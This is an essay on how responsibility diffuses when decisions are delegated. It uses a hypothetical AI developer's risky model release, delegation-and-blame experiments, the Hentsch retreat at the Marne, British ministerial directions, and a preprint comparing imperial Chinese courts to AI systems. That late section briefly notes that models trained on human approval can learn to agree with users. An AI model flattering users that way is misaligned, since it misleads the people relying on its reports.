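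If the committee says it only advised and the executive says she relied on the committee, nobody is left to answer for the release. The two excuses are hard to accept together, because the more she relied on the advice, the more the committee settled the outcome. Both could be valid if everyone worked carefully and no competent person would have found the danger. Braham and van Hees call it a responsibility void when people's combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. A forum should be willing to accept that this has happened, but only after checking that someone asked the obvious questions.

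### "It would have been released anyway"

An executive who signs a release may well be right that it would have gone ahead without her, because if she had refused, her replacement would probably have signed. Thompson objects that if this excuses her, it also excuses the replacement and everyone else who could have signed. He therefore changes the causal test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. The executive's signature passes this test even if someone else would have signed in her place.

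Some philosophers would disagree that she is responsible for the outcome. Peter van Inwagen, whose position *The Inevitable* describes as traditional, holds that people are morally responsible for a consequence only if they had alternatives. If Tarn was certain to release the model whatever she did, she might not be responsible for the fact that it was released. She would still be responsible for signing, and for anything she could have changed about the release. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Thompson suggests that regulators may have had to accept the greater risks of deep-water drilling but could have insisted that oil companies spend more on safety. An executive who couldn't stop a release might still have obtained two more weeks of testing or limited the release at first to a small group of customers.

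The excuse is more interesting when the alternative is a competitor's release. Two of Parfit's cases help here. In both, X tricks me into drinking a poison that causes a painful death within minutes, and Y kills me painlessly before it takes effect. In the first case, Y is simply another murderer. In the second, Y acts because he knows I am about to die anyway, and because he can save your life only by doing something that kills me immediately as a side effect. Parfit thinks Y acts wrongly in the first case and rightly in the second. In the first, I would have died unless both had acted differently, so they harm me together. In the second, I would have lived if X had not poisoned me, so X alone is responsible for the harm.

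Suppose a rival has already published a model with the same dangerous abilities, and Tarn releases its own only because defenders can use it to find protective measures. Tarn's release resembles Y saving your life, and the excuse seems sound if the release adds nothing to the danger. The excuse fails if Tarn would have released the model whatever its rival did. It also fails if two developers each release because they expect the other to. In that case no harm was already under way, and there would have been none if both had held back.

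### Answering for what one could not control

All three excuses help people avoid responsibility they should bear, but blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to think that an open valve had closed.

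The two-page summary misled Tarn's executive much as the light misled the control-room operator. But unlike an operator, she had the power to demand the full report, delay the release or hire more evaluators. The comparison fits better if a company names a safety officer as accountable but gives her no budget, no access to the evaluation team and no power to hold a model back, since she would then serve the company mainly by taking the blame.

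That difference in power is also the basis for defending strict role responsibility, under which an officer answers for bad outcomes in her area even if she wasn't at fault. The defence works only if she accepted the post freely, knowing its terms, and the post gave her powers that match what she answers for. The sanction should also suit the role. It may be fair to remove an executive after a disastrous release without calling her a bad person or sending her to prison.

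Thompson objects that sanctions lose their effect as incentives when they fall on people who could not reasonably believe themselves responsible. An officer who expects to lose her job however carefully she works has less reason to take care, though she also has less reason to stay ignorant, because ignorance will not protect her. Thompson would make specific people answerable for an organisation's design, so that they have to find and correct its structural faults before the next disaster. Under this approach, Tarn's executive need not have known about page 41, but somebody would answer for a procedure that let a manager summarise his own team's doubts for the committee. Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two aims conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with colleagues. He also admits that his solution to the problem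 of many hands adds to the number of people involved.

Strict role responsibility does not excuse the manager. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so an executive can accept full responsibility without reducing his. The board can dismiss her for what happened under her authority and also discipline him for what he wrote.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

A resignation at the top often ends the inquiry. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, at least in political organisations, and often cut short the search for others who were responsible. He thinks accountability should match responsibility for the outcome. When many people are involved, those who contributed are less likely to see that they did, and others are less likely to hold them to account. Experiments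 can show how observers assign blame, but a forum may also have its own reasons to spare individuals.

The bipartisan commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson finds this choice understandable but objects that the commission's phrases "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled" left reformers without the names of the people, or even the offices, that had failed to do these things. If Tarn's board wrote after a disaster that "the risk was not communicated", the manager, the committee and the executive would be just as responsible, but none of them would have to answer for it.

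## Experiments on delegation, voting and blame

Economists have tried to measure how blame shifts when one person passes a decision to another. In their experiments, volunteers play for real money, and one player can treat the others unfairly, either directly or through somebody else. Other players can then take money from those they blame, and the economists treat the amount taken as the measure of blame.

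### A game for four players

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, designed a game of this kind for students in Zurich. Four strangers share 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). One of them is A, one is B, and the other two are both called C. They can divide the points in only two ways. The fair division gives everybody 5, while the unfair one gives A and B 9 each and leaves each C with 1. A round goes like this:

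1. A picks the fair division, picks the unfair one, or hands the decision to B.
2. If A hands it over, B must pick one of the two divisions and can't refuse.
3. The computer chooses one of the Cs at random. That C may give up 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players, all from one of them or spread among them, though nobody can fall below zero.

Each C writes down what to do in every possible situation before learning what A and B did, so the experimenters can see how Cs would respond even to situations that never arise.

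B earns the same as A from either division and knows nothing that A doesn't. The design deliberately removes the usual reasons for delegating, such as expertise or lack of time. If A still delegates more often when the Cs can punish, the likely reason is to avoid punishment.

When A chose the unfair division directly, the Cs took an average of 4.27 points from A, leaving 4.73, slightly less than A could expect from being fair. When A delegated and B chose the unfair division, the Cs took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. A couldn't count on B choosing unfairly, because about 60% of the Bs chose the fair division, but delegating still earned A 5.93 points on average. The As seem to have seen this advantage, since 56% of them delegated when the Cs could punish, compared with 17% when the Cs could not. Each of these two percentages comes from only about 35 decisions, but the difference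 is too large to put down to chance.

The Cs took a total of 5.02 points from A and B when A made the unfair choice, and 5.27 when B made it. The blame moved from A to B without shrinking. These Cs acted roughly as if responsibility were a fixed quantity, perhaps because they could take away only seven points, though the idea is poor moral philosophy.

In this experiment, a large drop in the blame that A, in the role of the officer, could expect did not lead to worse treatment of the Cs. When the Cs could punish, groups ended up with the fair division 61% of the time if A could delegate and 63% if A could not.

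### Chance, luck and experience

Bartling and Fischbacher ran seven versions of the game, with 920 participants in all. In one, A could hand the decision to a computerised die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair division, matching how often Bs had chosen it. When the die produced the unfair division, the Cs took 2.98 points from A, more than twice as much as when a human delegate chose it. But they took 4.64 points from an A who chose it directly, so delegating to the die still reduced the blame on A.

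In another version, A could choose the fair division or delegate, but could not choose the unfair division directly. The Cs still blamed B more than A, taking 2.85 points from B and 1.53 from A, even though delegating was now the least kind thing A could do.

How much the Cs punished A for delegating depended a good deal on luck. When B turned out to be fair, they took only 0.24 points from A, although A had done exactly the same thing as an A whose delegate was unfair. Similarly, an executive who signs without reading will probably face little trouble if the model proves harmless.

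Another 96 students played ten rounds, with new groups each time. The Cs did not become harsher with experience towards As who delegated, and the As' rate of delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

### How much choice a delegate needs

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a measure of responsibility based on probability. Each player's responsibility is his or her share of the total increase in the chance of an unfair division. Based on how people played, that chance was about 39% before anyone moved. If A delegated, it rose to about 40%, the share of Bs who chose unfairly. B's unfair choice then raised it to 100%, so B bears nearly all the responsibility.

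The responsibility measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based on the unfairness of the outcome and 29% for one based on unkind intentions. It still underestimates A's share of the punishment. When calculated from beliefs collected from a separate group, it assigns A 2% of the responsibility after an unfair choice by B, but A received a quarter of the punishment.

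The measure works less well when the delegate has no fair option. Oexl tested this in a thesis chapter written with Zachary Grossman. The experiment took place at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 236 people, mostly students and staff, who earned an average of about $11. The first player could divide $20 equally among four people, or take $9, give $9 to the intermediary, and leave $2 for one of the other two and nothing for the last. The first player could also pass the decision to the intermediary, who could then choose only which of the other two got the $2. In a second version, the intermediary pressed a button and the computer chose at random.

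By the probability measure, neither kind of intermediary is responsible for the unfairness, because it was already certain when the decision reached them. But the people playing the losers still held the intermediary responsible when the intermediary had a choice.

| Who brought about the unfair division | Taken from first player | Taken from delegate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher: first player | 4.27 points | 0.75 points | 5.02 points |
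| Bartling and Fischbacher: delegate, free to be fair | 1.31 points | 3.96 points | 5.27 points |
| Oexl, choice version: first player | $2.58 | $0.95 | $3.53 |
| Oexl, choice version: delegate, limited to unfair options | $1.92 | $1.72 | $3.64 |
| Oexl, button version: first player | $2.17 | $1.06 | $3.23 |
| Oexl, button version: delegate presses the button | $1.64 | $1.20 | $2.84 |

Passing the decision to a powerless intermediary cut the first player's punishment by about a quarter, while passing it to a delegate with a real choice cut it by more than two thirds in the Zurich experiment. The participants and rules differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people notice when a delegate has little power. The button version had only 32 punishers, and the increase in the delegate's punishment there was too small to distinguish from chance.

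Suppose Tarn's executive has already decided to release the model and asks the safety committee only whether to release it on Thursday or the following Monday. The committee then resembles Oexl's intermediary with a choice, and by choosing a day it might receive some of the blame for the launch. The members might not expect this, since Oexl found that intermediaries in particular underestimated how much blame would shift to them.

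In the choice version, 15 of 40 first players delegated, 12 divided the money equally and 13 chose an unfair division themselves, although delegating would have left them about 80 cents better off on average. Oexl suggests that some avoided delegating because handing a harmful act to someone else may feel wrong.

### Judges with nothing to lose

In both of these games, the people who assigned blame had lost money. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, had an outsider assign it instead. One player could divide $10 with a poorer player, or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary. An intermediary who paid the full $10 had to keep all of it to break even, so the poorer player got nothing, as if the first player had kept the money. The outsider could then reduce the first player's pay at no cost.

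Across 64 participants, the average reduction was $5.22 when the first player kept the $10 directly and $4.30 when that player made $10 through a sale. At $7, the first player received almost the same punishment for either method. Thirty-six participants punished the direct route more harshly at least once, while 28 never did. Those who had sold the right on their own turn were more lenient towards sellers, and a board of former chief executives might be lenient for a similar reason. The effect also depends on the setting, since a version in which players took money instead of keeping it showed no reliable difference.

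The published article reports that even completely passive intermediaries reduced punishment. In a separate study, Coffman found that people who gave to charity indirectly were also rewarded less. If the same applies to safety decisions, an executive who acts through a committee may receive less credit for a wise delay and less blame for a bad release.

Oexl cites work by Paharia, Kassam, Greene and Bazerman in which participants judged unethical acts more leniently when they were done through an intermediary, but only if participants saw the scenarios one at a time. A board that reviews each release separately may therefore judge such indirect acts more leniently than it would if it compared several releases.

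### Hired agents and spokespeople

In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, outcomes were about as fair with delegation as without it, but delegation can also make outcomes less fair. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. As Bartling and Fischbacher describe the explanation, the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. If so, each behaves worse because the other is involved, which is closer to both taking less care than to one passing blame to the other.

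Being able to choose the agent probably makes a difference. Someone who repeatedly hires agents can favour those who share less, without ever having to ask them to be stingy. An executive who chooses her own safety committee has a similar opportunity, but Bartling and Fischbacher's players had to accept whichever player B the computer assigned them.

Machines can serve the same purpose. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. People cheated more when a machine reported for them, especially if they could give it a general goal instead of an explicit rule for lying. Vague instructions let them benefit from dishonesty without asking for it outright, much as Tarn's executive did in the version where she let the chair know what she needed.

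Involving another person can also backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, an experiment on delegating communication, spokespeople announced some decision-makers' unfair allocations. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decision-maker delivered the news. Spokespeople tended to express regret, while decision-makers were more likely to give reasons, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. *Shifting Blame?* suggests that involving another person protects the decision-maker only if observers don't suspect that this is the purpose.

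Observers also blame people for events they did not cause. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), an agent chose between a lottery and a safe asset on behalf of a principal, who received the payment and then divided money between the agent and a third party. The amount principals gave the agent depended on how the lottery turned out, even when the agent had chosen the safe asset. An executive who holds back a model may similarly lose standing when a competitor's release goes well, even if waiting was sensible given what she knew.

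### Votes

Voting divides a decision among several people. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2015), people voted one after another on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could punish individual voters, and they punished a voter whose vote settled an unfair outcome more than others who had voted for it. Some voters also seemed to choose their votes so that someone later would have to cast the deciding one.

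Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied conduct rather than blame. Participants could receive money if they agreed to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, each with eight mice, and all the group's mice died if even one member agreed. More people agreed in the groups, and their beliefs about whether their own choice would change the outcome explained much of the difference. The effect also appeared in a version about charity, and it grew stronger when people repeated the task.

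The rule in that experiment is harsher than majority voting, because a member's refusal saves nothing unless the other seven also refuse. The rule resembles a race in which one developer's release is enough to cause the harm.

### How far the games are from a release

The stakes in the Zurich experiment were small. A player could lose at most seven points, worth about $17, and would never knowingly meet the others again, whereas an executive can lose a career. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a firm of crisis managers that advertises interim executives who can make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leadership takes over "untainted by any residual negative feelings". The advertisement doesn't establish that this works, but it shows that the firm expects clients to pay for it.

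Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that these games measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through unequal divisions of money. Many participants may not have thought that anyone did wrong. In Zurich, 19 of 71 Cs took nothing from anyone after A chose the unfair division, and in Oexl's choice version almost half the recipients did the same. People would presumably feel more strongly about deaths than about $4, but they might not distribute the blame in the same proportions.

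The missing expertise matters more, because if B knew something that A could not easily find out, delegating would be reasonable, and observers might excuse A for better reasons than they had in the game. Nobody in the game had to investigate either, because the computer showed the Cs exactly who had done what, whereas Tarn's board would have to find out who wrote the summary and who read page 41. Such uncertainty can protect everyone involved. Bartling and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim in which recipients could not tell whether a poor outcome came from another player or from chance, and players used the doubt to hide selfish choices.

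### Advice without the power to decide

In most of these games the delegate makes the final choice, unlike a safety committee. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that companies hire consultants partly to shift blame for unpopular decisions, although consultants only advise. None of the seven versions of their game tests this, because B never gives advice. The Cs mostly punished whoever held the right to decide, which suggests that Tarn's executive would keep most of the blame after signing. But the Cs might have punished A less if A could show that B had recommended the unfair division.

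The spokesperson experiment comes somewhat closer, because the spokesperson had no say in the decision. Research on advice comes closer still. In Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997), people received advice on judgements that remained theirs to make. They moved their estimates part of the way towards the advice even when the adviser had less experience than they did. Harvey and Fischer argue that people take advice partly because it is awkward to reject help, partly to improve their judgement and partly to share responsibility, particularly when the judgement is important. An executive who follows her committee may therefore not always have been persuaded by it. However, the study did not measure whether people were blamed less for following advice.

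The prospect of blame may not make people more careful. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under particular conditions. It helps most when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's views tend to move towards them, and those who have already committed themselves to a position tend to look for arguments to defend it.

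Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for how a decision is made from accountability for its outcome. People who expect to be asked how they decided tend to weigh the evidence more evenly, while those who expect to be judged only on results may persist with a failing course, hoping to prove they were right to start it.

Tarn's arrangements do badly on several of these points. The executive briefs the board a week after the model goes on sale, when she already has a decision to defend. In the version where she tells the chair what she needs, the committee also knows which answer she wants. The board could meet her before she signs, ask how she weighed the evidence and not reveal its preference. She would then have a reason to read page 41 while she could still delay the release by two weeks.

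## Commanders, ministers and the staffs who acted in their name

Laboratory games last a few minutes, and the players learn exactly who did what. Armies and governments have delegated decisions for centuries, with far more at stake and usually with poorer records of who decided what. For each case, it helps to ask who held the office, who had control, what anyone wrote down and who took the blame.

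### The chief of staff's share

A senior Prussian general commanded alongside a chief of staff, who came from a small corps of specially trained officers called the General Staff. In *The Prussian German General Staff System and Its Impact*, Millotat (1991), a colonel in the modern German army, describes how the arrangement survived there. Only the commander may decide, but he must first listen to his General Staff officer, who may press him to make a decision and shares responsibility for the soundness of the advice. Millotat reports that allied generals in NATO, who were not used to this, often took unrequested advice from German officers for insubordination.

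Formally, this is required consultation, but unlike in Tarn's committee, everyone knows beforehand that the adviser is responsible for what he recommends. In practice, the commander and his chief of staff hid how they had reached a decision. Hans von Seeckt, a prominent chief of staff in the First World War, wrote that they settled matters in private and came out with a single view. By evening neither would remember who had given in, and military historians would never learn of the quarrel. Either man could sign the order. Troops may well fight better if they never see their leaders disagree, but a forum trying to establish who had pushed for a failed attack would have had little evidence.

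Millotat accepts that a strong chief of staff could dominate a weak commander. The usual example is Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, who ran the German war effort from 1916. Hindenburg held the higher post, but Ludendorff was said to do the thinking. Hindenburg compared their partnership to a happy marriage and doubted that an outsider could separate one man's merits from the other's. In October 1918 an order to the troops, issued in Hindenburg's name, rejected the American president's peace terms while the government was still negotiating. The Kaiser let Ludendorff go and told Hindenburg to stay. Seven years later Germans elected Hindenburg president. Ludendorff took the blame for the order partly because people believed he was in charge and partly because Hindenburg was too popular to lose.

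The pair may not have been typical. *A transitory phenomenon*, an article on German commanders and their chiefs of staff between 1866 and 1918, argues that historians have carelessly projected this one partnership onto the whole army. In its account, commanders had far more influence than their chiefs, even when the commander was a prince who might seem to owe his post to his birth. The chiefs' power also came partly from bad telephones and early radio, and it had shrunk severely by 1939. Poor communications matter for the most famous case of a staff officer deciding in his superior's name.

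### Hentsch at the Marne

By 8 September 1914 the German advance on Paris was in trouble. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from his First Army, and radio messages could take eight hours or longer to arrive. He had heard nothing from the First or Second Army for two days. A gap of about fifty kilometres had opened between them, and British troops were moving into it. According to Holger Herwig's *The Marne, 1914*, Moltke believed he could not leave headquarters. He sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, who headed an intelligence section and had visited both armies three days earlier.

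Moltke gave Hentsch his instructions orally, the last of them in private, and neither man took notes. On the drive, Hentsch told a captain that he regretted having no written orders and wished Moltke, or at least someone more senior, had gone instead. He feared he would become the scapegoat for whatever he did.

Hentsch reached the Second Army that evening. Its commander, Karl von Bülow, said his men were in no condition to strike a decisive blow, and either he or a staff officer described the army as "cinders". Hentsch said the First Army would have to withdraw and that he had full authority to order it. Early the next morning, he and Bülow's staff agreed that the Second Army could hold its position only if the First Army pulled back to join it. Hentsch left at six. Shortly after nine, after an airman had reported enemy columns heading for the gap, Bülow announced his own retreat without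 having consulted Moltke or the First Army.

Hentsch needed more than five hours to reach the First Army, on roads full of supply wagons and wounded men. There he met its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl. The army's commander, Alexander von Kluck, was two or three hundred metres away, but neither officer sent for him. Kuhl objected strongly because he thought his right wing was about to turn the French flank. Hentsch repeated the word "cinders", invoked his full authority and ordered a retreat in the name of the supreme command. He drew the new lines on Kuhl's map in charcoal. Kluck issued the formal order fifteen minutes after Hentsch drove away.

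Moltke and Kluck held the offices, but their staff officers, Hentsch and Kuhl, settled the First Army's retreat between them. Kuhl was moved partly by Hentsch's authority and partly by his report that the Second Army was a wreck and already falling back. If that was true, even a victory over the French could not have saved the First Army's other flank. Kuhl relied on Hentsch's account, although Herwig notes that he could have sent an officer to Bülow by aeroplane. Tarn's manager softened a warning and Hentsch sharpened one, but in both cases the people who had to act knew the evidence through someone else's wording.

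### What the inquiry settled, and what it did not

Hentsch asked for an inquiry in 1914, and the army held one in 1917. A false rumour spread in Germany that a court martial had convicted him and that he had been shot. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024) gives the inquiry's findings, which Ludendorff signed. In 1922 *The Field Artillery Journal* reprinted this extract from an article by a retired British brigadier general. According to the findings, Moltke told Hentsch to bring back a clear picture of the front. If the right wing had already begun to withdraw, he was to direct the movement so that it closed the gap, and he could give binding orders to do so. The inquiry found that Bülow had independently decided to retreat, so this condition had been met by the time Hentsch spoke to Kuhl, and Hentsch had not exceeded his powers. Ludendorff left it to historians to judge whether the retreat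 was necessary.

Hentsch claimed wider authority than this, writing that Moltke had empowered him to order the whole army back if he found it necessary. The inquiry found that he could command the First Army only because Bülow had started to retreat. Hentsch had spent an evening and a morning discussing that retreat with Bülow and his staff. He didn't order it, but he helped to bring it about, and his own authority depended on it. The inquiry didn't address this when it called Bülow's decision independent.

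The inquiry had few written records. Herwig finds only one contemporary document on the mission, a report Hentsch wrote a week afterwards, and other witnesses gave their accounts to the official historians about a decade later. Moltke died before the inquiry met. The General Staff was also judging one of its own, which might cast doubt on its verdict, but Kuhl, who had as much reason as anybody to complain, agreed that Hentsch had stayed within his authority.

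Historians still disagree about Hentsch's role. The German official history gives about fifty pages to his mission and describes German units on the verge of victory everywhere until he appears. Herwig rejects this account, holding Bülow responsible for setting off the retreat and Hentsch fully responsible for making the First Army join it. Edmonds sees nothing unusual in Hentsch's conduct, since by a custom going back to the war of 1870 liaison officers could give orders in their chief's name. But custom can't have settled the matter, because Herwig describes four other officers whom headquarters sent to the Sixth Army that summer with no power to command anybody. According to a more recent account, *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, it is still unclear whether Hentsch could order a retreat.

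Historians also disagree about whether the retreat was a mistake. Herwig thinks the Second Army should have stood firm, but he cites other scholars who call Bülow's decision sound. A HistoryNet article on the battle reports that Moltke's own chief of operations later doubted whether even a victory by Kluck would have decided the war. If his doubts were justified, Hentsch was blamed for losing a chance at decisive victory that the Germans never had.

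Formal sanctions had little to do with who held office or who had control. Within a week the Kaiser had put Moltke on sick leave. Bülow became a field marshal the following January, and Kluck kept his army until shrapnel wounded him in March. Hentsch was promoted and received one of Prussia's highest decorations in 1917. His punishment came from public opinion, and he died in February 1918, so he could not answer the memoirs of the 1920s.

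Herwig believes Kluck and Kuhl should have demanded a written order from Moltke or the Kaiser. Sending for one would have taken about two days, long enough to finish the battle they thought they were winning. They had no established procedure for demanding a written order, whereas officials in one part of British government have one.

### British ministers and their officials

British law gives many powers to ministers, and officials use most of them. During the Second World War an official at the Ministry of Works signed an order requisitioning the factory of Carltona, a food company. The company argued that the order was invalid because the responsible minister had never considered it. In 1943 the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, reasoned that no minister could attend personally to everything the law assigned to him, so the official's decision was, constitutionally,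 the minister's own. The minister had to answer to Parliament for it, and would also have to answer for giving important work to somebody too junior to do it.

Under Carltona, a minister answers for a decision made in his name even if he took no part in it, so a court usually has no reason to ask who made it. One exception came in 2020, when the Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A more junior minister had approved his detention, but the law required the Secretary of State to consider it in person. The principle belongs to public law and would not bind Tarn, but a developer's own policy could either let the executive act through her staff or require her to consider the evidence herself. The second rule would have little effect unless she left some record of what she had considered.

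For a minister, answering to Parliament occasionally means resigning, and for decades the textbook example was the Crichel Down case. The Air Ministry acquired 725 acres of Dorset farmland before the Second World War as a bombing range. The land later passed to the Ministry of Agriculture, whose officials planned to let it as a single farm. They rebuffed Toby Marten, a naval officer who wanted to buy back the land, part of which his wife's family had owned. Marten campaigned until the government set up an inquiry, which in 1954 found no corruption but criticised several officials by name. The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned. Generations of students learned that he had taken the blame for mistakes his officials made without his knowledge.

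Government papers opened in the 1980s support a different account. I. F. Nicolson's book *The Mystery of Crichel Down* (1986) and an article the next year by the legal scholar J. A. G. Griffith argue that the officials had been carrying out a policy Dugdale knew about and supported. He resigned largely because Conservative backbenchers hated the policy. On this reading, the officials were publicly criticised for doing what their minister wanted, and convention prevented them from defending themselves. The government had not accepted the rule for which the case became famous. In the debate that followed, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend an official who had acted reprehensibly and without the minister's knowledge, but must still account to Parliament for what happened.

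People wrongly blamed an adviser for the retreat at the Marne, which a commander had started, and wrongly credited a minister with taking the blame for his advisers at Crichel Down. Both legends lasted for decades before new papers came to light. Herwig's work on the Marne relied on diary extracts that historians could consult only after East Germany collapsed in 1990.

### "Put it in writing"

The most senior official in a British department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. If a minister proposes spending that the accounting officer considers irregular, improper, poor value or unworkable, the officer can refuse to go ahead without a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. If the minister issues one, the officer carries it out and the minister answers for the decision. The papers go to the state auditor,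 and departments now normally publish them.

In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the head of Britain's aid department, asked for a ministerial direction before paying towards the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which his officials considered a bad use of aid. Douglas Hurd, the Foreign Secretary, gave it. When the auditor examined the project two years later, Parliament could see who had advised against the dam and who had overruled the advice. In 1994 the High Court held the funding unlawful. Directions are now published sooner. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the senior official at the Home Office, told the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that he lacked the evidence to show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to be worth the money. She directed him to proceed, and the public could read both letters within days.

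A direction lets the minister get her way, but it makes the override visible and attaches her name to it. It also records the adviser's opinion, which the adviser can't later deny and the minister can't claim to have followed. An AI developer could copy this fairly easily. If the chair of a safety committee advised against a release, the executive would have to instruct the staff in writing to go ahead, and both the advice and the instruction would reach the board the same day. That would strengthen the committee, since few executives would enjoy writing such an instruction, but it could also make the committee reluctant to object and force the executive to write one.

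A direction would not have helped at Tarn, though, because the committee recommended the release and the executive had nothing to override. A direction exposes a disagreement between an adviser and the person who decides, but it does nothing about a warning that never reaches either of them. The British version also covers only spending, for which officials have fairly settled tests. A safety committee would need to say in advance what level of risk, or what gap in the testing, would oblige it to ask for a letter.

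### Three Chinese courts

In *The Chancellor Trap*, a preprint on the use of AI in government, Niu (2026) discusses warnings that get lost before they reach the person who decides. The paper uses three episodes from imperial China to explain how the people between a ruler and the evidence can gain control while the ruler keeps every formal power. Niu calls the ruler's right to decide *auctoritas* and the capacity to process information *potestas*, a distinction close to that between formal and real authority.

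In 207 BC, near the end of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the Second Emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed, asked whether the chancellor was mistaken and turned to his officials. Some said nothing, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said that it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had this last group prosecuted. The emperor could see the deer for himself, but his officials had learned that they could be punished for honesty, so from then on he could not trust their reports about anything he couldn't see.

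In the second, the Tang emperors of the eighth century were recovering from a great rebellion. They found their civil service too slow for military business, so they used palace eunuchs to carry urgent orders. Over time these messengers gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which let them influence his decisions without forging anything. Niu points out that if news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign, the famine played no part in his decision.

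The third mechanism is control of drafting. In 1380 the founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of chief minister so that he could govern alone, and he and his successors faced more paperwork than one man could read. Secretaries began to attach a slip to each document with a proposed reply, which the emperor approved or changed in red ink. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject one he had to go back through the case and write a reply himself.

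All three mechanisms are easy to find at Tarn. The committee member who wanted to wait risked annoying his colleagues. The committee received a long report on a Thursday and met the following Monday, which left little time to read it. Everybody relied on the two pages the manager wrote.

The history needs more caution than Niu gives it. The deer story comes from Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the dynasty that replaced the Qin and may have passed on a tale that suited that dynasty. Late Tang eunuchs commanded the palace army as well as handling documents, so it is hard to tell how much of their power came from the documents. In 835, when the emperor and some of his ministers tried to destroy them, the eunuchs' troops killed the chief ministers and a great many others. Under the Ming, eunuchs often wrote the red-ink replies for the emperor, and a grand secretary who wanted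 his drafts approved needed their cooperation. For years the Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, left documents unanswered and official posts empty, which limited the power of those who drafted for him.

A drafter could still be blamed later, as happened in the same reign. While Wanli was a boy, the senior grand secretary Zhang Juzheng effectively ran the government. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his honours and confiscated his family's property.

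Niu matches each mechanism to a feature of current AI systems. Developers train models partly on human approval, which can teach them to agree with the user, as the officials agreed with Zhao Gao. Search tools that feed documents to a model pass on only the highest-ranked ones. A fluent draft is easier to accept than to check. The comparisons are helpful, but Niu overstates them by calling the Ming procedure "structurally identical" to a person approving a model's output. Zhang Juzheng had allies at court and a programme of his own, whereas a search tool has neither and its buyers can replace it.

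The remedies in the preprint depend less on the history. Niu proposes that AI systems list the documents they retrieve but leave out, with a reason for each. People approving high-stakes drafts would have to wait for a set period and look at the evidence first, and each draft would come with a written case against it. A safety team independent of the product team would have the power to stop a release, and its record would have to show that it had sometimes done so. If the first remedy had applied to people, Tarn's manager would have had to list what he cut from the report, including the untried tricks on page 41.

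### Counting what nobody recorded

Three dramatic episodes cannot show how common the problem is, so Niu adds a statistical test covering ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The test compares each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, with whether a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year. When a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance of a recorded failure fell by about ten percentage points, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method narrowly passes that threshold but can use only six of the countries, because the other four had recorded failures either in every year or in none. The index showed no relation to the number of failures per head.

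Niu reads this as a sign that well-organised administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them. However, the database draws on press reports and other public sources, so a country with no entries may have had no failures or only unreported ones, and Niu concedes that the figures cannot be used to tell which. The theory is also about who filters a minister's information, which an index of online services does not measure, and many AI failures happen at private companies. The test would give the same result if digital governments were simply better at avoiding failures.

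Niu returns to cases to argue that silence can hide harm. Australia and the Netherlands both score very highly for digital government. The Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Dutch tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as suspected fraudsters, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. In both countries the harm built up for years before it became a national scandal.

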